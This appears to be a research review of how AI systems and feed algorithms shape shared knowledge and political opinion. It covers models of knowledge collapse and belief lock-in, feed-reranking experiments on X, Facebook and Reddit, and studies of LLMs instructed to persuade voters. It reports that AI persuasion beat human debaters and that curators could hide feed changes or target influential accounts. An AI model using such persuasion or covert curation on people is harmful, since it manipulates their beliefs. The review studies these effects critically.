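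They prove that the local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator, and that replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. In the proof, the right answer is 100 for both topics, and people who know nothing about a topic start at 0. With a single aggregator, the consensus on rents is 100 times the city's share of the total influence, and the consensus on harvests is 100 times the countryside's share. The two shares add up to 1, so the two answers add up to 100, when each should be 100.

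Without AI, the divided society above scores 78 on rents and 22 on harvests. Two local aggregators can raise these scores to 94 and 75 if each updates with a ρ of 0.8 and receives a weight of 0.3 from the island it learns from and 0.1 from the other. A global aggregator that reached 94 on rents could reach only 6 on harvests.

The theorem depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that ignorance counts as a belief of zero, which lowers the average. In practice, someone who knows nothing about harvests would often write nothing about them, and an AI trained on her posts would learn nothing false. The second is that the global aggregator uses the same weights for every subject. An LLM need not do that, since people with first-hand knowledge of farming probably write much of the text about farming. The theorem is a good argument against treating everybody as equally informed about everything,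 but a weaker one against a single large system that can give more weight to people who know the subject.

Researchers could measure that ability by asking a general assistant and a set of specialised ones about matters that only a particular town or trade knows well, and comparing their errors. If the general assistant did as well as the specialised ones on every topic, it would not be the kind of aggregator that the theorem describes. The paper leaves the case of several global systems with different weights for later work.

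### When good advice removes the reason to learn

The averaging model gives people their starting guesses and leaves out the effort of forming them, such as going to the march to look. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens to that effort when AI gives good personal advice.

In their model, a decision goes well only if a person understands both the general situation and her own case. A parent considering moving her child to another school, for example, needs to know about the town's school budget and her child's needs. By going to meetings and asking around, she learns about both, and some of what she finds out becomes general knowledge others can use. She doesn't count this benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make. An AI that gives her accurate advice about her own child gives her less reason to make that effort,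 so other residents learn less about the budget.

General knowledge also goes out of date. In slightly simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge X changes like this:

X(next) = 1 / (D + 1 / (X + C))

X is how precisely people know the general facts, C is how much their efforts add to X in each period, and D is how much the world changes between periods. If D is 0.1 and X starts at 5, X stays at 5 when C is 5. If AI permanently halves C, X falls, but only to about 3.9.

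Collapse therefore requires effort to keep falling as general knowledge declines, and a single halving is not enough. Effort does keep falling in this model, because facts about one's own case are useless without general knowledge. A parent who doesn't know how the school system works, for example, gains nothing from learning more about her own situation. As general knowledge declines, people have less reason to learn, and their reduced effort lowers general knowledge further.

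Whether this spiral can eliminate general knowledge depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The critical value is an elasticity of 4, where a 1% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about 4%. Below that value, better AI advice reduces general knowledge but cannot eliminate it at any finite level of accuracy. Above it, a society has two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, and its starting point determines which it reaches. More accurate advice raises the amount of knowledge a society must start with to avoid the bad outcome. Past a certain accuracy, the good outcome disappears, and knowledge collapses from any starting point.

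An elasticity above 4 is a demanding condition, since a 10% fall in the reward would have to cut effort by about a third or more. The authors point out that institutions can keep effort steadier, as medicine does by requiring years of training. Professional reporters might have a similar effect on public knowledge because, unlike casual readers, they go to council meetings as part of their job.

In the model, better pooling of what people have learned always makes them better off and collapse less likely, so the model does not count against every kind of central curator. Personal advice improves people's lives up to some level of accuracy but harms them beyond it, because the loss of shared knowledge eventually outweighs the benefit of better advice. The paper also considers making AI advice deliberately less precise, to preserve people's reasons to learn. An AI assistant both pools knowledge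 and gives personal advice, and the results are similar in a version of the model where AI does both, provided the improvement in pooling isn't too large.

The collapse results from assuming that personal advice has no value without general knowledge and that the baseline AI supplies none of that knowledge itself. An assistant that both advised on the child and explained the school budget would weaken the spiral. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that activity on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to generative AI, and that Wikipedia shows a similar pattern for subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These findings fit the claim that AI reduces public contributions, but they don't yet show a spiral. Researchers could test for one by comparing programming languages for which AI advice is equally good but public documentation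 has shrunk by different amounts. If the model is right, programmers will put less effort into learning where the documentation has shrunk more. If they instead put in more effort to fill the gap, the spiral stops.

### Mistaking an echo for a second opinion

People cannot become overconfident in either of these models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop between people and AI will lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly shift. Lock-in is a state in which beliefs, values or control become very hard to change. The paper deals with beliefs and values, not with whether a ruler could lock in political power.

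In their formal model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate a number. Unlike in the averaging model, they all get a fresh, imperfect measurement in every round, so people working alone would get closer and closer to the truth. Each person combines her own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, giving more weight to the one with higher confidence. The AI combines all the people's estimates in the same way. The number λ₁ is how far the AI accepts each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is how far each person accepts the AI's. A value of 1 means the stated confidence is accepted in full, and 0.1 means it is counted at a tenth.

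The error enters because each person takes the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains her own. She counts her own belief twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence and returns it to everyone. In one trip from the people to the AI and back, confidence multiplies by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

The echo fades and beliefs approach the truth if this number is below 1, but the echo grows if it is above 1. With 200 people and both λs at 0.1, the number is 2, so confidence doubles on every trip. After ten trips the echo of the earliest measurements is about a thousand times as strong, while new measurements have added only a small, constant amount each trip, so the group's initial error becomes practically permanent. The theorem as printed refers to people's private estimates, which would approach the truth in any case, so it makes sense only for the combined estimates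 tracked in the numerical simulations.

The condition for lock-in assumes that the AI becomes more confident with every additional person it hears. Under that assumption, lock-in looks easy to reach. With 100 people, it is enough for both λs to exceed 0.1. If the AI instead treated the public as one source and gave each person a share of 1/(N − 1), population size would cancel out and lock-in would require λ₂ to be above 1. People would then have to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust per person tends to shrink as a group grows, so a large population does not guarantee lock-in.

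They also simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred agents, each played by the small LLM GPT-4.1-Nano, started with opinions taken from a Reddit forum on topics such as population decline. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", played by the same LLM, which had read and summarised all their opinions. Opinions converged on all four topics. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not stepping down earlier. The agents began in two camps on this question, with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

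Plain averaging with equal weights would have left the agents' beliefs near 0.5, so something else pushed them to one side. The cause may be the growing confidence that the formal model describes, or a tendency of the LLM, which played both the authority and everyone who listened to it. The instructions also told each agent how much to trust the authority. The simulation shows that the loop can produce convergence among copies of one model, but this is weak evidence about people.

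The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's GPT models through one website over a year. Qiu and colleagues used an LLM to extract the concepts from users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. They scored the diversity of the concepts from 0, where all are identical, to 1, where all are unrelated. Their main measure covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

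Over the year, diversity on this measure fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked at the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on those dates would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. When the researchers studied the most active 1% of users and adjusted for who they were and what else had changed, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance.

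Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Even if the new versions caused them, that would be evidence for only half of the loop, the models' influence on users. A new model might narrow what people write about because of its style or abilities, without learning anything from them. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe, since someone who asks ten questions about the same law may doubt it.

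Lock-in depends on the assumption that people treat the AI's answers as independent evidence even when those answers repeat their own earlier views. An AI company could test this feedback loop by randomly giving some users a model retrained on recent conversations and others a model retrained on material from outside the loop. If opinions became narrower and firmer only in the first group, the loop would be the likely cause. In a smaller experiment, researchers could tell some users that an answer draws on what people like them had said earlier. If those users then trusted the answer less, disclosure could reduce the double counting.

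### When sharing makes errors grow

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, follow errors instead of beliefs. They measure how far people's beliefs are from the truth, and ask whether the distance shrinks or grows as people and AI systems learn from each other. Once the differences between individuals have faded, two equations describe the whole system:

society's error (next) = m × society's error + b × AI's error

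AI's error (next) = γ × AI's error + (1 − γ) × society's error

The first factor, m, is how strongly people pass errors to one another, and b is how strongly the AI passes errors to people. Each combines a few simpler quantities:

m = (1 − δ) × (1 − μ) × s

b = (1 − δ) × μ × (1 − κ)

Here δ is the share of error that people catch or forget in each round, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, and κ is the share of the AI's error that a regulator filters out before anyone sees it. The factor s measures how much an error is amplified as people repost it and platforms promote it, so an error grows by 30% if s is 1.3. The system is stable if m + b is below 1, which means that errors fade away. If the sum is above 1, even small errors grow from round to round.

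The share of old material in the AI's training, γ, doesn't appear in this condition. It affects how quickly errors grow or fade, but not which happens. This is compatible with the averaging model, in which the speed of updating affects where beliefs settle but not whether they do.

Bos and Bosi conclude that a society that relies more on AI needs stronger filtering, but their own condition does not support this. They derive the conclusion for societies that would be stable without AI, where s × (1 − δ) is below 1. In such a society, m + b is below 1 for any share of AI even with no filter, so no filtering is needed. In a society that is already unstable, more AI reduces the need for a filter. For example, if s = 1.3 and δ = 0.1, errors would grow by 17% a round without AI. To restore stability, the regulator has to remove 64% of the AI's error if AI supplies 20% of people's information, but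 only 8% if it supplies 50%.

This happens because the equations multiply errors by s when people pass them to one another, but not when the AI delivers them, so more use of AI means less of the gossip that makes errors grow. This assumption may be too favorable to AI. If people are more likely to share a confident, well-written AI answer than a friend's remark, s itself would rise with the use of AI. The equations can show that errors would start to grow but not where they would stop, because they are approximations that hold only while beliefs remain close to the truth.

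The shape of the network matters less here than in the averaging model. The condition for stability stays the same if the network has homophily or a small core, such as a few large platforms and accounts that everyone follows. But homophily makes errors last longer inside separate communities, and errors that begin in the core have far more influence on what everyone ends up believing. A regulator with a fixed budget would therefore achieve more by filtering the core than by filtering everyone equally, and a curator who wanted to spread an error could also target the core.

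The instability therefore depends on the assumption that sharing amplifies claims, and AI retraining cannot cause a runaway without it. Researchers could estimate s × (1 − δ) by tracking false claims, such as the fake videos of Maduro's capture, and comparing how many people newly accept each claim with how many drop it in each round of sharing. If false claims usually lose more believers than they gain once no new fakes arrive, the product is below 1 and the loop that Bos and Bosi describe would die out even without a filter.

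## Field experiments that changed real feeds

The formal models assume that people's views move towards what a system shows them, and field experiments measure how far. Researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users, leave other users' feeds alone, and survey both groups afterwards. They choose users at random because people who pick a certain feed for themselves may already hold different views from those who don't.

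During the 2020 US election, academics ran several such experiments on Facebook and Instagram in cooperation with Meta, which owns both, and began publishing the results in 2023. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists four of the changes: showing posts in chronological order, showing fewer reshared posts, demoting sources that shared the user's politics, and removing political adverts. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement. Yet none of the four changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization or other political attitudes.

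Meta's part in the research led to a dispute in print. Gauthier and colleagues, who studied X without the company's help, cite two pieces in *Science* on concerns about studies that depend on the platform they examine: a 2023 commentary, "Independence by permission", and a 2024 letter by Bagchi and colleagues. They cite the letter when they warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing. This would matter because the comparison group gets the platform's ordinary feed. If a company made that feed calmer for the election, the researchers would be comparing a chronological feed with an unusually calm algorithm, and they could learn little about the algorithm in a normal year from finding no difference. The objection weakens the 2020 results as evidence that feeds are harmless, but it is not evidence that feeds have an effect.

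Later researchers ran experiments without the platforms' permission. One team paid users to change a setting, and two others wrote browser extensions that rearranged the feed before users saw it.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let each user choose between For You, the algorithmic feed, and Following, which showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Gauthier and colleagues recruited American users through the polling firm YouGov, assigned each at random to one of the two feeds, and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The study therefore contained two experiments, which measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for the first group and off for the second.

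| Final survey | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved the three answers by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures. The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would put the average person who switched at about the 55th percentile of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

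Partisanship and affective polarization did not detectably change. Party loyalty usually forms over many years, while most people's opinions about an investigation still in the news are less firm. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views changed little, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these views. If it had reversed the effect of switching the algorithm on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. It rose by 0.017 SD, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 (calculated from the reported P value), so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the asymmetry.

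Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts that people kept following. They collected the first 100 posts that participants would have seen under each setting. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 21.5% in the chronological feed. The share of conservative posts was also higher, at 17.1% compared with 14.6%, while the share from news organisations was lower, at 11.3% compared with 26.7%. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so these new follows would still affect what people saw after they turned the algorithm off. After seven weeks, a chronological feed would have shown people who had switched 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had not. Most users had been on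 the algorithmic feed before the study, so when they turned it off, they still followed accounts that the algorithm had helped them choose.

The same mechanism could explain why the chronological feed had no political effect in the 2020 experiments, which also took the algorithm away from people who had long been using it. People who leave a platform also stop seeing the accounts they followed there, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized.

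The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift. The researchers had data on whom people followed for only 556 of the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed. They also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, which would directly test whether the new opinions last. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and more of them used X for news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for these differences, but some unmeasured trait, such as a wish to control what they see, could have made these people respond differently.

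### Moving hostile posts up or down

An LLM lets researchers change one kind of content in a feed and leave the rest alone, whereas replacing the whole feed changes many things at once. Hostility between political sides was an obvious kind of content to change. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking raised the amount of hostility towards the other side in users' feeds by 0.24 standard deviations compared with a chronological feed. The tweets it selected also made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

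Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested the effect of moving hostile political posts within people's X feeds. They described the method in a 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their For You feed to a server each time they opened X. An LLM then checked every political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased judgement of politicised facts. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. About a tenth of the posts in an ordinary participant's feed did.

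The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added hostile posts that matched the user's politics for another. Each group had its own control group.

Participants who saw less hostility ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. Both results are only just statistically significant, and the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The finding is more credible than either result alone because the two changes went in opposite directions in separate groups of people. When asked short questions within the feed, people who saw less hostility reported about 5 points less anger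 on a 100-point scale, but the survey after the study found no difference in emotions. The changes had no significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reshared posts.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the team removed no posts because doing so might raise concerns about censorship. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still find the demoted posts, but exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% compared with the control group, nearly as much as if they had been deleted. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants across all the groups whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing. This helps researchers keep participants from guessing a study's purpose, but it would be just as useful to a curator who wanted to hide changes to the feed.

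The choice of features was also a political judgement. Few people would defend threats of violence, but opposing a compromise with the other party is an ordinary position in a democracy. The LLM also needs some view of what an unbiased judgement of the facts would be before it can label one as biased. A post is demoted only if it has four of the eight features, so one of these alone is not enough.

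### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer experiment, with 9,386 participants, on Facebook, X and Reddit. Their browser extension sent the first 50 or so posts from a platform to a server and displayed what the server returned. Each participant got either the platform's ordinary ranking or one of five new rankers, most of which judges had picked in an open competition. The project ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but by the last survey, in January, participants had been using the rankers for only three or four months.

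Several of the rankers used bridging, which favours material that people on opposed sides both value. A ranker based on engagement, by contrast, can promote a post that delights one side and infuriates the other.

Two of the rankers judged this from the tone of a post or comment. *Uprank Bridging* used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to score six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. It then put the items with the highest average first. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* subtracted points for two groups of negative qualities:

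score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering, stereotyping and scapegoating, while toxicity covers insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Each of the three terms is an average between 0 and 1. For example, an invented comment about a hospital closure tells a moving story about a sick child and then calls the governor's voters idiots. It scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.4 for divisive rhetoric and 0.6 for toxicity. A second invented comment, a dry account of the hospital's budget, scores 0.3 for bridging and 0 for the others. *Uprank Bridging* ranks the story first. The formula that subtracts for divisive rhetoric and toxicity lowers the story's score to 0 and ranks the budget account first. Neither formula includes a score for truth, so a polite but false comment could rise under both.

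*Diverse Approval* used an LLM to predict, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post. A post qualified if both scores were at least 3, and the lower score set its priority. A post with scores of 5 and 2 has the same average as one with 4 and 3, but only the second qualifies. The ranker replaced every post on politics or social issues in the main feed with one that qualified, and added more if such posts made up less than 15% of the feed. X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to posts, relies on a similar rule but uses ratings from real people. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check the LLM's predictions against such ratings.

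A rule based on the lower score gives each side a veto. It keeps out partisan abuse, but it can also exclude accurate reports that one side would rather not read. A central curator that used bridging everywhere might therefore make the public calmer but less informed.

The other two rankers added particular kinds of posts. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political posts, about a fifth of the feed, with ones that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats or Republicans. One example in its instructions was Texas producing more solar energy than California. *Add News* inserted posts from 95 news outlets rated highly for reliability, a quarter of them from the left, half from the centre and a quarter from the right. These posts matched the subjects each person usually read about and made up at most 15% of the feed.

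| Ranker | Affective polarization (SD) | Experience of the platforms (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| *Add News* | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

An asterisk marks results that pass the 5% significance test. The index of affective polarization combines feeling thermometers with questions about having friends in each party. For all five rankers together, it fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move the average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, which is not significant at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in the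 United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the rankers would have reversed two and a half years of growth. The comparison is fair, but the average participant still felt nearly 39 degrees warmer towards their own party.

The statistical evidence is modest. Even if the rankers had changed none of the study's ten primary outcomes, at least one would still have passed the 5% significance test by chance about 40% of the time, assuming the outcomes were independent. All five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, which is some evidence against a chance result. But they were all compared with the same control group, so these are not five independent confirmations.

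The effects on time spent differed between platforms. The paper's headline figures are 0.32 more minutes a day on X, 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit. These almost exactly match the results for the two tone-based rankers. A simple average over all five rankers gives smaller changes of about 0.13 more minutes on X, 0.29 fewer on Facebook and 0.12 fewer on Reddit. Either way, the changes amount to seconds a day. Still, they show that a platform's own ranking is not always the one that keeps people there longest, so a company can make its feed less divisive without necessarily losing its audience.

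People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD, on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of this difference. Both filled part of the feed with posts from accounts the user did not follow, and news is often unpleasant. Yet *Add News* was also one of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarization.

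The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or how much violence people thought the other party would support. They also did not improve knowledge of the news, which is the result that matters most for shared understanding. Participants saw five recent headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to be false, and had to say which events had happened. People who received *Add News* did no better than the control group, although the ranker had been showing them reliable news for months. For the five rankers together, Democrats' scores barely changed, while everyone else's fell by about 0.15 SD. The paper does not explain the drop, and it may not recur in another study, but anyone building a curator to give a whole society the same facts would need to know whether it was real.

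### How the results fit together

| Experiment | Change to the feed | People and period | Political effect | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with Meta | Chronological order, fewer reshares, fewer like-minded sources, or no political adverts | Facebook and Instagram users, 2020 election | None detected | Chronological order lowered engagement |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 4,965 X users, about 7 weeks in 2023 | On: 0.12 SD towards conservative views; off: none detected; no change in partisanship or affective polarization | On: engagement rose by 0.14 SD |
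| Piccardi and colleagues | LLM moved hostile political posts down or up | 1,256 X users, 10 days in 2024 (7 with changed feeds) | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees cooler towards the other party | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankers that reordered, replaced or added posts | 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, 6 months in 2024–25 | Polarization index down 0.027 SD; gap between parties down 1.5 degrees | Slightly more time on X, less on Facebook and Reddit |

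The two shifts in degrees measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, which can also shrink when they cool towards their own side. Exposure also differed greatly between the studies. In the ten-day study, participants had their X feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day. In the longer study, the extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so it recorded about eight and a half minutes a day across all three platforms combined.

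The experiments disagree less than they appear to in the table. X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by a few percentage points and cut the share of news by more than half. Users' opinions on current events shifted, but their feelings about the parties did not. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts, and users' feelings about the other party changed. A feed's effect on people seems to depend on which material it adds or removes, so finding that one change had no effect is little evidence about the effect of a different change.

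A curator's degree of control over a feed is a poor predictor of how much opinion changes. *Diverse Approval* let an LLM choose almost every political post in the part of the feed it handled, yet it had the smallest effect on polarization of the five. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had nearly the largest effect without removing any posts.

### From one person's feed to everyone's

These experiments estimate how changing one person's feed affects their views when almost everyone else's feed stays the same. If a central curator changed every feed at once, the effect could be larger or smaller, because people also influence one another.

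Suppose that a new feed moves a person's views directly by d, and that she also picks up a share s of the average change among the people around her. If everyone gets the new feed, the total change T is:

T = d + s × T, which gives T = d / (1 − s)

This holds as long as s is below 1. In an experiment with a few thousand participants scattered among millions of users, the people around each participant hardly change, so the researchers measure only d. If d is 1.5 degrees and s is 0.5, changing everyone's feed would shift the average by 3 degrees. If s is 0.8, the shift would be 7.5 degrees. But s could be negative if people reacted against the views spreading around them. At −0.5, the shift would be only 1 degree.

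None of these experiments measured s. Stray and colleagues expect s to be positive for their rankers, because less polarized users tend to like and share less polarizing posts. They also expect politicians and journalists to write more constructively once a widely used algorithm rewards it, an effect that no experiment on a small group can produce. But some writers might learn what the classifiers reward and make the same attacks through personal stories and polite language. A platform could test for these effects by changing the feed for every user in some cities and comparing them with cities where it changed nothing.

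An effect on users shrinks, however, when it is averaged over a whole population. If one adult in five used a platform and its algorithm shifted those users' opinions by 5 points, national opinion would shift by 1 point, not counting any influence those users had on other people. That could decide a close election, but it is much too small to determine what most people believe.

Multiplying a seven-week effect to get a yearly one would be a mistake. In the X survey, people who had just switched to the algorithmic feed gave nearly the same answers as those who had been on it all along. Their views of Zelensky, for instance, were 40.9% and 41.0% negative. The two groups were not randomly chosen, so the match could be a coincidence, but one would expect it if the feed's effect reached its limit within weeks. Stray and colleagues likewise argue that users finish adjusting to a new algorithm in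 about three months. Neither study can show what would happen to people who grew up with a single curator and had no earlier habits or opinions to compare it with.

Participants also kept all their other sources of information. Half of those in the experiment with five rankers said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media alone, most of it beyond the extension's reach. If one curator controlled every source, people would see less that contradicted it, so its effects could be larger than the small ones in these studies.

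No one in these studies tried to make people believe a particular claim. X's algorithm predicts reactions, and its effect on opinion may be a by-product. The researchers' rankers followed fixed rules and targeted hostility, stereotypes or knowledge of the news. A curator promoting a single claim could test which posts persuaded which people and adjust the feed every day, although users who noticed might trust it less. The closest result is that X's feed led people to give higher priority to inflation, immigration and crime, which goes a little beyond nudging an opinion.

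Hiding a fact is even harder to study this way. A researcher can remove every mention of an event from one person's feed, but that person's colleagues will have read about it and may tell her. The experiment would probably find that removal makes little difference to what she knows. If the same posts vanished from everyone's feed and from every other source, her colleagues could not tell her about the event.

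## Experiments on AI answers and persuasion

The operator of an AI assistant can choose both the facts in its answers and their slant. To study the effects, researchers instruct an LLM to argue for a position or describe an event in a certain way, then compare the opinions of people who read its output with those of a control group. The effects are often larger than in the feed experiments, but researchers took most of the measurements within minutes after people stopped reading.

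### What makes an assistant persuasive

The most extensive study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 LLMs, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the LLM's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained among people who had talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

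A static 200-word message written by an LLM shifted people's views by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model added about 3 more. This contradicts a smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), in which interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The smaller study also found no clear gain from tailoring messages to the reader. Similarly, giving the LLM personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points in the larger study.

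A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training did. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently. Hackenburg's team also trained some models specifically to persuade, and a small open model then did at least as well as the older GPT-4o. A company with millions of conversations to learn from could presumably train a more persuasive model. But its rivals could also build a persuasive model cheaply, so persuasive skill alone would not give a central curator a lasting advantage.

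### Voters and their candidates

Chatbots moved voters' views of candidates less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or one supporting Donald Trump, two months before the 2024 election. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

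Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, so the chatbots may have had little new to tell them. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about a third of the American effect remained after a month, and that one in 25 participants in the US, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, said they had changed their voting intention. Lisa Argyle, commenting on the study in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, thought that the chatbots mostly made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

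A chatbot that agreed with a voter strengthened her support only slightly, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,968 people and the older GPT-4. Part of the reason may be that someone who already rates a candidate at 95 out of 100 can only move up by 5.

### Debate champions and canvassers

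These studies compared AI with no message or with adverts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The first three were about British policy questions, and the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

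| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

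The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in a short time, and there is little sign that it understands people better than a good debater does.

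The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, four and a half months after the first. Still, a single conversation of about 14 minutes had a measurable effect about ten months later,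 which is surprising and makes it less likely that participants had simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

### Persuasion and accuracy

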